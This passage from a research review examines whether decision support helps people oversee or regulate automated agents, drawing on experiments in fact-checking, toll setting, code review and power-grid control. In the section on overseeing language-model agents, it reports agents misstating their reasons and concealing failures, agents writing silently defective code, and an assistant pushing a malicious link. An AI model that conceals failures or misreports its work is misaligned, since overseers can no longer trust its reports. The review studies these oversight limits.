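And as with the congestion warnings, an official who correctly expects a jam still has to work out which toll would prevent it.

### Evidence without a verdict

The main earlier summary of this research is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of experiments) by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) cites the meta-analysis's finding that people and AI working together frequently do worse than one of them would alone. People find it harder to add anything when the AI is better than they are. The combination is more likely to work well when the people are better than the AI, or when the AI does only part of the task.

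Decision support only has to improve on what the person would do alone, so requiring the person and AI together to outperform both is too strict a test. If advice from a program that is right 90% of the time raises a person's accuracy from 70% to 80%, the advice has helped, although the program would have done better alone. Applying the break-even rule requires the person's accuracy with and without advice, measured separately for right and wrong advice. Later experiments provide these figures and also compare different ways of presenting the same advice.

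Jain and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, asked people recruited online to check sentences written by Google's chatbot. Trained fact-checkers had already labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations as evidence, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. It was right on 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences. The main comparison used the 280 sentences on which it was least confident, and it was right on only 60.5% of those.

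There were ten groups, averaging 72 people each. One group worked unaided, and the others saw different parts of the AI's output. The table shows six of the groups.

| What the group saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results | No significant change | No significant change | 68.7% |
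| Search results and selected evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | About 45% | 69.8% |
| Verdict and confidence score | Significantly higher | Significantly lower | No significant change |
| A debate: two outputs arguing for opposite verdicts | No significant change | No significant change | 64.9% |

The 45% is calculated from the group's other two figures. By that figure, people did about 16 points worse with the full output when the AI was wrong (p < 0.001), even though the screen showed warnings in several places that the information could be misleading. Adding a confidence score to the full output did not prevent the loss.

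With the full output, people gained about 15 points when the advice was right (g) and lost about 16 when it was wrong (h), so the advice had to be right about 53% of the time for them to break even. It was right 60.5% of the time, and people gained 2.5 points overall, which was not statistically significant.

Compared with people who worked unaided, the group that saw only search results and evidence did 8 points better when the AI was right and no worse when it was wrong. But they still disagreed with the AI's correct verdicts, which they couldn't see, about 21% of the time, compared with 14% for people who saw the full output and 29% for people who worked unaided. Leaving out the verdict and reasoning prevented over-reliance but eliminated nearly half of the reduction in under-reliance that the full output achieved.

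Neither search results alone nor the debate reduced under-reliance. Jain and colleagues suggest that people may have ignored both. The debate was twice as long as the next longest aid, and the AI had not been trained to argue both sides, so this was a weak test of debate.

The best form of advice therefore depends on how reliable the software is. If the gains and losses in the table stayed the same, showing the full output would raise accuracy more than showing the evidence whenever the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. The gains and losses would probably change somewhat on easier sentences, but Jain and colleagues found that some other forms of advice worked better than evidence when the AI was more confident.

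### The benefit disappears with practice

There is stronger evidence that verdicts do harm than that quotations help. The quotation aid, Evidence, was the only one of nine aids that significantly raised overall accuracy (p = 0.023). If none of the nine had any effect and the tests were independent, at least one would produce a p-value that low about 19% of the time.

Evidence no longer helped significantly in a later round, when people from the same pool had become better at the task. Their unaided accuracy on the difficult sentences had risen from 67.3% to 74.1%, and the full output with a confidence score now lowered accuracy to 70.0% (p = 0.004). We would expect this from the limits on g and h, since more skilled people have less to gain from advice and more to lose.

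Offering people more money for accuracy didn't solve the problem either. In a separate test, Jain and colleagues offered to double people's hourly pay if at least 80% of their ratings were correct. With the bonus, unaided people did better on the sentences the AI had got wrong, but people who saw the verdict, evidence and reasoning still did much worse on them than unaided people.

Using the AI's verdict when it was confident and asking people only about the other sentences worked better. The AI alone was right 87.7% of the time. Taking a majority vote of unaided people on the 280 difficult sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and using people who saw the evidence raised it to 91.3%. But the groups differed in more than the aid, as in the toll experiment, because the unaided ratings came from the first round and the aided ones from a later round open to people who had already practised.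 When Jain and colleagues later ran both groups at the same time, accuracy was 90.3% without the evidence and 90.5% with it, so practice may explain most of the apparent benefit of the evidence.

### Showing two possible answers

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried showing people two possible answers instead of one verdict. The questions came from existing tests of reading comprehension, graduate-level science, fact-finding and other skills. For the questions on which the AI model GPT-5-mini was least confident, 46 people saw its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. The researchers compared them with people who had answered the same questions without the suggestions.

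On 122 such questions, the model's own answer was right 46 times and wrong 76 times. When it was right, the suggestions raised people's accuracy from 43.5% to 60.9% (p = 0.006). When it was wrong, accuracy rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, but the increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.213).

Accuracy did not fall in either case, so the break-even rule gives no minimum reliability here. The model was right on only 38% of these questions, but people's overall accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%.

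Xu and colleagues nevertheless describe the pattern as over-reliance. When the model's main answer was wrong, people adopted one of the two suggestions 61% of the time, and were right in only 22% of those cases. They could be right because one of the suggestions was sometimes correct. People who rejected the suggestions were right 28.9% of the time, but the difference could be due to chance.

People followed bad advice, but it lowered their accuracy little because they rarely knew the answer anyway. Wrong advice could remove at most 19.3 points of accuracy here, compared with 61.5 points in the fact-checking experiment. This may explain why the suggestions did no measurable harm, so the lack of measurable harm doesn't show that two suggestions are safer than one.

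The contrast between right and wrong advice is also less certain than the two p-values suggest. Only one gain was statistically significant, but the 12-point difference between the gains has a p-value of about 0.09. Participants could also use the internet and other AI tools as long as they did not rely on AI exclusively, so the comparison is not strictly between people with AI and people without it.

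A second aid broke each question into smaller ones and asked people mainly about those on which the model was unsure. People who used it were slightly less accurate when the model was right and slightly more accurate when the model was wrong, but neither change was significant. The aid worked well on questions that required looking up several separate facts, but failed completely when people had to judge whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. In one conversation, the assistant had tried to get the user to click a malicious link, and the aid broke the task into ten questions about gardening. A regulator could face the same difficulty with an aid that divides a traffic problem into separate questions about each road and never asks where the cars are going.

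Xu and colleagues also had less success than Jain and colleagues with letting the AI decide when to ask a person. Their best method was right on 69.3% of the full set of questions, compared with 68.9% for the model alone. People were right where the model was wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, and the model's confidence did little to identify those questions. An official who sees only the cases where a toll program has low confidence would likewise miss the program's confident errors.

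### Does it help to judge first?

Xu and colleagues noticed that people sometimes took the first suggestion when the second was right, and think anchoring could be the reason. But the model had rated the first suggestion as more likely, so it may have been sensible to prefer it. A clearer test is to check whether people judge better when they commit to an answer before seeing any advice.

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested this with criminal cases. In the first of two experiments, 150 people in Spain each read three cases and rated the probability of guilt as low, medium or high. Each case had seven witness statements, which all pointed towards guilt or all towards innocence. A supposed AI system also rated each case, correctly for the first two and wrongly for the third. About half of the participants, chosen at random,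 gave their own judgement before seeing the AI's rating, and the rest gave it afterwards.

In the third case, where the AI's rating was wrong, 66.2% of the people who judged before seeing it were right, compared with 36.8% of those who saw it first (p < 0.001). In the other two cases, where the AI was right, seeing its rating first helped. Of the people who saw it first, 63.2% judged both cases correctly, compared with 35.1% of those who judged first.

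In the second experiment, 260 participants rated nine cases on a scale from 0 to 100. Wrong advice moved their ratings about 10 points away from the correct end of the scale, while right advice moved them about 3 points closer. Agudo and colleagues found no significant benefit from right advice in guilty or innocent cases separately, but the combined test was significant (p = 0.022), so right advice probably helped a little. The advice was right two-thirds of the time, but on these figures it would have had to be right more than three-quarters of the time for its benefit to offset its harm.

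But judging first protected people only until they saw the AI's rating, which they then had to confirm or change as their final decision. In the first experiment, the share who were right in the third case fell from 66.2% to 43.2%. That is not significantly higher than the 34.2% among people who confirmed or changed the AI's rating without judging the case first (p = 0.256). In the second experiment, 31.3% and 29.5% got all three misleading cases right after seeing the advice. Agudo and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people resisted wrong advice better if they had answered first, so judging first may work for some tasks.

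Few people accepted the wrong rating. In the first experiment, 10 of the 74 people who had judged first did so, while 32 gave the right answer. The other 32 must have chosen "medium", the only remaining option. Many people apparently compromised between the witnesses and the AI, which would be consistent with anchoring.

Participants may also have been responding reasonably to a second opinion. They did not know how accurate the AI was, and learning that another judge disagrees is a reason to be less certain. An experimenter could separate anchoring from reasonable doubt by showing people a rating that they know to be random. If the rating still influenced their judgements, that would be anchoring.

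A recommended toll could influence an official's final choice even if the official has already written down a different one, much as the starting interval between prompts influenced the fleet supervisors. Agudo and colleagues suggest letting the person decide first, using the AI to flag possible mistakes, and having a third party review any disagreements. They did not test this arrangement, and the third party's review might take too long during a traffic jam.

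### Changing advice that was better left alone

People can also do worse by rejecting or altering good advice. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, asked 292 people, most of them students in Zurich, to predict how American high school students had ranked in a maths test. Participants saw a short profile of each student and chose to receive a prediction from either a statistical model or another person, knowing that both were equally accurate on average. One group had to submit the prediction as it was, and the other could change it.

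People preferred the model's prediction 66% of the time even when they could not change it. Letting them change it raised this share by 7 points but made the final predictions slightly worse, with an average error of 18.0 percentiles instead of 17.4 (p = 0.04). People changed 63% of the predictions, so the problem was not that they approved everything without thinking.

They were also less likely to change the worst predictions. They changed 60% of those with large errors (at least 26 percentiles) and 64% of the others (p = 0.02). Their changes averaged 9.6 percentiles when the error was large and 11.3 when it was smaller.

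This result is less worrying than it sounds, because participants had little chance of identifying the worst predictions. They saw the same profile as the model, and a large error usually meant that a student had done unexpectedly well or badly for someone with that profile. A toll official may have information that the software lacks, such as that a football match has gone to extra time. The experiment provides little evidence of how well people correct advice when they have such information.

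Sele and Chugunova conclude that human involvement can increase the use of automated advice but reduce accuracy. Whether the increased use is worthwhile depends on what people would do without the advice. In this experiment, the 7-point increase in uptake would make up for the less accurate predictions only if people who turned down the model had an average error above about 24 percentiles. Their error was lower than that because the alternative to the model was an equally accurate prediction from another person.

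Like the MIT fleet experiments, this one had no group that worked without help, so the advice may still have been useful to participants even though their changes made it slightly less accurate.

### Can people learn which advice to disregard?

The participants in Zurich never found out how accurate their predictions were, so they couldn't learn from their mistakes. *Algorithmic Advice as a Credence Good* (Biermann, Horton and Walter, 2022) tested whether feedback or an explanation would help. A credence good is one whose quality buyers can't judge even after using it, such as a car repair that may have been unnecessary.

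In an experiment by Biermann and colleagues, 1,263 participants made estimates with the help of an algorithm. They could not verify how good the algorithm was. Explaining how it worked helped them recognise that it was biased, but made their estimates considerably worse. Showing them the right answer after every round improved their performance. An article in The Parliament Magazine describes what appears to be the same experiment, and reports that people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations even after an explanation and several rounds.

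People recognised the bias and still did worse, perhaps because they came to distrust the algorithm's good advice as well, or because they overcorrected for the bias. People can know that advice is flawed without knowing when to reject it or what to do instead. For example, a regulator who hears that a toll program tends to recommend tolls that are too high would still need to know by how much, and on which roads.

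It is also harder to give feedback to a regulator than to someone making estimates, because an estimate has a right answer that the experimenter can reveal. An official who accepts a recommended toll sees what happens with that toll, but not what would have happened with the one they had in mind. If traffic improves, the official can't easily tell whether the advice was good or the rush hour was ending. The official could alternate between the two tolls on comparable days, but this takes time and requires the cars to respond in the same way throughout.

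## What is known about people who oversee language-model agents?

People who oversee language-model agents often miss the agents' mistakes and feel confident anyway. In one small test, a clearer display helped people find errors somewhat faster, but it did not help them find more. People in these studies reviewed a single agent's work and could correct or reject it, so they were not regulators. Two other studies measured collective welfare, one in simulated populations with no human overseer and one among people who bargained with AI help. No experiment appears to have tested whether decision support helps someone regulate a population of these agents.

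### Fast agents and long records

A language-model agent is a program that uses a language model to plan a task and carry it out, for example by browsing websites or editing code. In the toll game, a map showed everything the cars did, but a language-model agent may search, click, write and run programs in a single task, and the record of its steps can be too long to read.

Many agents ask their users to approve actions, and users who face a stream of requests stop paying close attention. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that this makes human oversight unreliable. If an agent requested approval for 200 actions in ten minutes, its user would have three seconds for each. Reading a summary of the actions saves time, but the overseer then depends on whatever wrote it, which is often an AI system. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that agents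 can misstate the reasons for their actions and conceal failures in their reports.

They also argue that people who hand work over to agents gradually lose the skills they need to judge it. Their position paper draws on earlier research and includes no new experiment.

### A clearer display, but no more errors found

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a better record of an agent's work helps people find its mistakes. It reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, browses the web and runs code. Its standard display lists its steps with screenshots and summaries.

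In the first study, people used the standard display. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them worked out the right answer.

The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished task. When the agent's answer was wrong, people recognised this 39% of the time with a flowchart of its steps, 52% with a short text that cited evidence, and 65% with a list of the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. The list took the longest to review. Each type of summary was tested on different tasks, which may explain some of the gap in accuracy. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable.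 A flowchart makes that mistake easy because it can show a sensible sequence of steps even when the agent carried one out badly.

For the third study, the researchers built the list into a new interface. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and clicking on it opened the relevant part of the record. Each participant judged four answers with the standard display and four with the new interface, and half the answers were wrong.

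| | Standard display | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Wrong answers spotted | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time when spotting a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The counts in the table are calculated from the averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report. Accuracy rose slightly with the new interface only because people accepted two right answers that had been rejected with the standard display. People did not find more errors with the new interface.

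The time saving could be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval includes zero. The interval for the increase in confidence barely excludes zero. Participants could also use the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden some of the difference between the displays.

The interface's green ticks may explain the increase in confidence. The researchers added them by hand but followed the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the interface still showed a tick. A regulator could face the same problem with a dashboard that summarises what fleet owners' agents report about themselves, because it would be easier to read than the reports but no more accurate.

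### Checks that could not reveal the fault

People can also check an agent's work actively and still look in the wrong place. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each, with an AI agent to write the code. The code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it failed an automatic test and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect: it was wrong but passed the test. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the test covered only basic functions.

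Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did at least one check beyond the automatic test, such as running an example or asking the agent to review its code. But many of these checks could not have revealed the defect.

In one task, the program had to keep a running total of a customer's charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds. A test with a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the error, because the total should then be zero, but a test with a cancelled charge would not have.

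In 35 of 71 cases, participants produced evidence that could reveal the defect, and they fixed the defect in 26 of those. They fixed two more defects without such evidence. Of the 43 defects they failed to fix, they lacked the evidence for 34, misread it for five, and recognised the defect but could not fix it in the other four. The paper's conclusion that participants "never produced" the evidence is too strong, since they produced it in about half the cases.

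Participants' confidence was little help in identifying the failures. On a scale from 1 to 5, it averaged about 4.2 when they had fixed the defect and about 4.1 when they had not. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 for 34 of the 43 faulty programs. An organisation that reviewed only the work its overseers felt unsure about would have missed most of the faulty programs.

The share of silent defects that people fixed rose from 28% to 51% after Dissanayake and colleagues showed them their results for the first three tasks. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but they had become better at recognising defects. Everyone received this feedback, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

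Visible failures may also make people more alert, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. The second figure is tentative because it comes from only six people.

A regulator would find it harder to gather revealing evidence than these programmers did, because the programmers could run a test in seconds without consequences, while a regulator has to try a toll on real traffic.

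### Taking the plan as a guide to the work

Developers use shortcuts when they oversee agents at work. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them from the researchers' own company. The developers rarely watched their agents work. They preferred to agree on a plan beforehand, hand over small tasks and review the results.

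During these reviews, many assumed that the agent had followed its plan and that passing tests meant the code was correct. They also skimmed code and summaries for anything odd, and trusted the agent when it used tools they did not know. One developer gave the same request to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed, although agreement helps only if the agents tend to make different mistakes.

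Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, because nobody has time to read everything an agent produces. Interviews cannot measure how often a shortcut lets an error through. But in the programming experiment, every silent defect had passed a test, which shows how relying on passing tests can fail.

Language-model agents' statements can be a poor guide to their behaviour. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) studied joint decisions and found that agents' views of who was responsible for a decision had little connection with how far they compromised. The agents moved towards their partners' positions about as much as people did, but showed little of the mutual adjustment found in pairs of people. An official who asked such agents how they would respond to a toll, or who looked only at their average response, could form a wrong mental model of them.

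### Overseeing policies instead of actions

People who cannot review every action can still choose the general instructions that an agent follows. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, argue that these instructions are the natural thing for people to oversee. Their example is many AI assistants sharing an online service that slows down when they overuse it. A user can tell an assistant to show restraint or to take as much as it can, but has no time to approve each request.

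To find out how these choices affect everyone, the researchers had three AI models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini) write strategies for three games. Half of the prompts asked for a strategy that favoured the group and half for a selfish one. The models described each strategy in words and then turned it into a program that a person could read and test before use. This produced 9,216 programs.

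In the first game, each player starts every round with one point and either keeps it or contributes it. The contributions double, and all players share them equally. Everyone gets 2 points if all contribute, and 1 point if nobody does. In a group of 4, a player who contributes a point gets half of it back and loses 0.5 points. In a group of 64, the player gets back only 0.03 points and loses 0.97. In the second game, at least half of the group must contribute to prevent a disaster. In the third, players harvest a resource that regrows unless they take too much.

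Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users, each using one of the models with either the group-minded or the selfish instruction. After playing several games, each user looked at another user's earnings and sometimes copied that user's choices. The chance of copying was 50% if the two had earned the same and 73% if the other user had earned more by the largest possible margin. A few users also switched at random. The table shows the averages at the end of 100 simulations, each lasting 2,000 generations. Welfare is 0% at the lowest total the game allows and 100% at the highest.

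| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Group-minded users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Group-minded users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributing points | 65% | 40% | 4% | 11% |
| Preventing a disaster | 57% | 18% | 23% | 9% |
| Sharing a resource | 91% | 56% | 15% | 19% |

With 64 players, the first game ended with an average of about 1.04 points per round, when full cooperation would have given everyone 2. This happened because users switched to the programs that earned more, not because the programs became more selfish. A regulator would therefore face a population that kept adapting even if no single program learned, and in the 2017 experiments, people who regulated adaptive agents did not get better results than the agents got when left alone.

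Part of the difference between small and large groups comes from the rules of the games. Players lost nearly twice as many points by contributing in the large groups, so selfishness would have been more rewarding there whoever was playing. A regulator could make contributing the better choice by charging players who kept their point, but the charge would have to exceed 0.97 points in a group of 64, compared with 0.5 in a group of 4.

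Inspecting policies one at a time may not reveal the danger. In the resource game, Gemini's strategies achieved good welfare in groups of 4, whatever the mix of group-minded and selfish strategies. In groups of 64, welfare was only about 50% even when all the strategies were group-minded, so an overseer who had tested them only in small groups would have approved them.

The simulation leaves out switching costs and brand loyalty, and Willis and colleagues present it as an indication of risk rather than a forecast. They suggest large populations of agents may need reputation systems, ways to communicate or limits on what agents can do. They tested none of these, and no person regulated the agents.

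### Better results from a less popular aid

In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) measured the collective results of 243 real people in 81 groups of three. Players traded coloured chips that were worth different amounts to different players. Each group's score was the total value its trades created, as a percentage of the maximum possible.

Each group played three games, each with a different form of help from the same AI model. An Advisor recommended a move, a Coach commented on the player's draft, and a Delegate made the move itself without giving the player a veto. Players could ignore the help on any turn. Afterwards, 44% of players said they would choose the Advisor for another game, 19% the Delegate and 15% the Coach, while the rest wanted no AI.

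Groups with the Delegate scored highest, about 8.4 percentage points above the 53.7% average of groups without AI. The p-value was 0.033, but rose to 0.10 after a correction for testing three kinds of help. Groups with the Advisor and the Coach scored 0.6 and 2.6 points above that average, and neither difference was significant. The groups without AI also came from an earlier study, as in the experiment on congestion warnings, and their players may have differed in other ways, so the evidence that the Delegate helps is suggestive at best.

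Zhu and colleagues think the Advisor helped less because people interfered with its good proposals. Players who asked it for an offer changed 29% of its suggestions, more often making the trade smaller than larger. But the trades that players proposed with AI help were about as numerous and as valuable with the Advisor as with the Delegate. Nearly nine-tenths of the extra value in the Delegate games came from trades that people proposed without AI help.

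The Delegate's offers may have encouraged other players to make better ones. Alternatively, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that skilled bargainers may have chosen to play for themselves when the only help available would have taken over their turn. The gain is larger than expected from the AI's own skill. Groups scored 59.5% when the AI played all three seats in a simulation, while people with access to the Delegate scored about 62% even though they used it for only half of their offers. Time pressure may also have contributed, because players spent more than 10 of their 60 seconds per turn waiting for the AI to respond.

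The people in this experiment bargained to increase their own earnings, whereas a regulator of the same market would set its fees or rules and own no chips. The experiment gives some reason to doubt that the aid people like best is the one that most improves the group's result, but it does not show which aid would help a regulator.

### No direct test with a regulator

*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the closest study to the missing experiment. It had an AI planner set income taxes for up to 100 language-model agents that played workers. Its taxes produced higher total welfare than those from a standard economic formula. Because no person set the taxes, the study is evidence about automated regulation, not about whether advice helps human regulators.

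In other work, people control an agent of their own. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compares approving every action, leaving approval to another AI model, and writing standing rules in advance. People who can block an assistant's actions are supervising it, but the comparison covers one assistant at a time.

No experiment appears to have compared how people regulate a population of language-model agents with and without decision support. The 2017 study of congestion warnings remains the only direct test, and language-model agents may be less predictable than the cars in that study. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* found that giving agents a simple persona changed how much risk they took, so a regulator's understanding of the agents could become outdated whenever an owner reworded a prompt.

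## Which kinds of support look most promising, and how should they be tested?

Teaching regulators how the agents respond looks more promising than warning them about congestion. Limiting how often regulators may act also looks promising where the agents are simple, and it appears to be the only one of these measures that researchers have tested on regulators. The evidence for teaching comes from people who fought simulated battles or managed simulated projects. Two other designs, a simulator and a set of options with evidence for and against each, come mainly from power-grid control rooms. Nobody seems to have published results on whether they make the grid run better. An experiment with about 900 people could compare the main kinds of support.

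### Teaching regulators how the agents respond

Shen and colleagues argue that support should help regulators understand how the agents behave, instead of "fixating on controlling current or future system states". In the toll game, this support could be a running record of each toll change and what the cars did next. After a few changes, an official might see that a 20-cent rise drove a tenth of the cars off the road to C but a third off the road to B. That would suggest the cars on the road to C have a stronger reason to be there.

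Feedforward is guidance that arrives before a decision, and outcome feedback is information about the decision's results. Gonzalez tested both in *Decision Support for Real-Time Dynamic Decision Making Tasks* (2005). Gonzalez, Martin and Hansberger report in *Feedforward Effects on Predictions in a Dynamic Battle Scenario* that feedforward improved learning and retention in that study, which suggests that people kept the benefit after the guidance stopped. Outcome feedback had no effect. A toll official who only watches the traffic after each change is relying on outcome feedback.

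Sengupta and Abdel-Hamid reported a similar ranking in *Alternative Conceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Environments* (1993). Participants managing simulated software projects did best with cognitive feedback, which is information about how the task works and how their decisions relate to it. Those given feedforward came next, and those given outcome feedback did poorly. The record of toll changes would be a kind of cognitive feedback, and a briefing on the cars' destinations would be feedforward.

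The battle study by Gonzalez and colleagues is less encouraging. Students with no military experience played a strategy game in which they defended an airfield with 135 units. One group read the same ten pieces of advice from an army officer before each of ten battles, and the other had none. The advice did not reliably improve the students' predictions or their chance of winning, although the group that read it won faster in the last five battles. The analysis covered only nine people in each group, so it would usually have missed any effect smaller than about one standard deviation. The advised group had the advice before every battle, so the study doesn't test whether its effects last without it.

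The study also suggests how a lesson can partly help. The officer had told the students to destroy enemy helicopters at once, and doing so did help to decide battles. The group with advice based its predictions partly on how many helicopters it had destroyed in the previous battle, but it had not yet worked out which of its own units to protect while destroying them. Similarly, an official who learns that C is most cars' destination would know what to watch but would still have to work out which toll to change.

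The main drawback is that support takes attention. According to *Cognitive Support for Real-Time Dynamic Decision Making*, keeping track of a system and choosing what to do compete for the same attention, and some kinds of support made people perform worse. An official can't watch a traffic jam while studying a record of last week's tolls. Teaching officials before or between shifts would be safer. In the 2017 experiments, participants practised on cars that chose routes at random, but they could have practised on the cars they were about to regulate.

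A lesson also goes out of date when owners update their cars' software, and the official then needs a new one. If the cars are adaptive agents, the lesson has to cover how they learn as well as what they currently prefer, so it will probably take longer.

### Trying a toll in a simulator first

A simulator would let the official see a toll's likely effect before setting it, so they could experiment without disturbing real traffic or using up a toll budget. This might help with the conflict that Shen and colleagues described, in which regulators need more power to learn about adaptive agents but have less time to learn when they have that power.

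Power grid engineers already explore possible changes by hand with simulation tools, according to *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025). The paper is part of AI4REALNET, a European project on AI for the control rooms of power grids, railways and air traffic. The project has also developed "what-if" displays to help operators understand AI systems, according to *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, a progress report on CORDIS, the European Union's research website.

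Power grids are easier to simulate than roads because electricity follows known physical laws. How cars respond to a toll depends on their owners' software, so a toll simulator has to estimate it. Suppose 70 cars are on a road with capacity 60, and the official wants 50. The simulator is set to divert one car for each extra cent of toll, so the official raises the toll by 20 cents. If each cent really diverts only half a car, 60 cars remain and, by the speed formula from the toll game, the road carries 30% less traffic than it would with 50 cars. If each cent diverts two cars, 30 remain and the road carries 36% less.

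In both cases, though, it carries more than two and a half times as much as it did with 70. So a rough simulator could be good enough for a badly jammed road, provided the diverted cars don't jam another one. It would be much less useful for fine adjustments. The example shows how much error is tolerable, but not how much the simulator adds, because an official without one would also raise the toll on a jammed road.

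The simulator also needs the right data. In Barman and colleagues' two cities, the same toll moved the same number of cars but shortened trips in one city and lengthened them in the other. A simulator built from car counts alone would not distinguish the two cities. It would predict the traffic correctly in both but could still recommend the wrong toll in one. With adaptive cars, a prediction that is right for the next minute may also be wrong for the next hour, after the cars have learned which roads are now slow.

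No experiment appears to have compared toll-setters with and without a simulator. A cautiously designed simulator would show toll-setters a range of possible outcomes and then compare its prediction with what happened, so that they could learn when to doubt it.

### Several options, with evidence for and against each

TenneT, which runs the high-voltage grid in the Netherlands and large parts of Germany, uses a tool called GridOptions to deal with overloaded lines. It looks up to 24 hours ahead and proposes several ways to reconnect lines at substations so that power takes other routes. The proposals are designed to differ from each other and to strike different balances between keeping the grid secure and keeping the plan simple. Operators compare them in a table, check how heavily each one would load particular lines, and can open a drawing of the exact switches.

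Leyli-abadi and colleagues write that showing evidence for and against a range of options reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance. This is plausible. An operator who sees that one plan needs a single switch but leaves a line near its limit can decide whether that risk is acceptable today, while an operator given only a recommendation can just accept or reject it. The approach also resembles the evidence-only display that protected fact-checkers from wrong verdicts. But none of the published work on GridOptions described below tests the claim.

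The tool seems to produce good strategies. *GridOptions Tool* reports that they are a significant improvement on taking no such action and on the strategies operators already knew. This tests the software, but the benefit to the grid also depends on whether operators use any of the strategies and which one they choose.

In *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool for Power Grid Congestion* (2025), Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues evaluated the tool with all eight senior operators who use it. All scores range from 0 to 100.

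| What the evaluation measured | Operators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Completing 11 steps in the interface | 8 | 90 |
| Trust in AI decision support | 8 | 69.2 |
| Ease of use | 3 | 91.7 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 3 | 0.0 |

The operators found the tool easy to use. No one failed a step, although four of the eight needed some help. The scores for workload and ease of use deserve less weight because they come from three people, two of whom the researchers chose for their excellent results in the first test. The evaluation included no comparison with operators working without the tool. Viebahn and colleagues point out that they included no situation in which the AI offered a poor solution, so the evaluation could not detect over-reliance. Completing the steps shows that an operator can find a strategy on the screen, but not that they can choose a good one.

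In a later project, *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026) studied what the tool should do next by listening to operators think aloud in two sessions in TenneT's control room. They concluded that the right support depends on how much time is left. A day ahead, the forecasts disagree, so operators need different sets of plans for different weather. Later they need a set of actions to take in stages as conditions become clearer. In an emergency they need one plan quickly. The proposed interface would let an operator fix one substation's settings and ask the AI to work out the rest.

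In this design study, Koster and colleagues did not measure whether operators made better decisions or whether the grid was less congested. The thesis behind it, *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025), adds expert feedback on the design. The lesson for tolls is that a list of options would suit an official planning tomorrow's rush hour, but someone with 20 seconds before a jam has no time to compare them.

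AI4REALNET may eventually produce the missing measurements. CORDIS reports that by September 2025 the project had defined 62 performance measures, 12 test scenarios, and procedures for assessing operators' workload and trust. The report's results are for algorithms. For example, a program trained to imitate good decisions outperformed other learning methods. The report gives no results from operators or on whether power grids, railways or air traffic ran better when people used the tools. *AINETUS*, Bessa's slides from February 2026, lists plans to integrate the components that April and to keep releasing software until the project ends in March 2027.

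Even good results would apply only partly to regulators. TenneT's operators are supervisors who can order changes to their own company's grid, and electricity, unlike autonomous cars, does not learn to avoid congestion. A tool that listed toll options would need a model of how other people's cars respond, so it would have all the simulator's weaknesses. If the model were poor, the tool could present several bad options, each with persuasive evidence.

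### A limit on how often the regulator may act

Limiting the regulator's power is cheap and needs no forecasting software. It also has the most direct evidence, because Shen and colleagues randomly assigned people to limited or unlimited power. The limit helped with simple agents but showed no clear benefit with adaptive ones, so a city whose agents adapt has little reason to expect much from a limit alone.

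In both the car study and the water study, the researchers think the benefit came from waiting between changes, but neither study required people to wait a fixed time. The toll budget, for example, allowed several small changes in quick succession. A different rule could allow a change of any size and then block further changes for two minutes. The official could then respond strongly to an accident but would have to wait before adjusting again.

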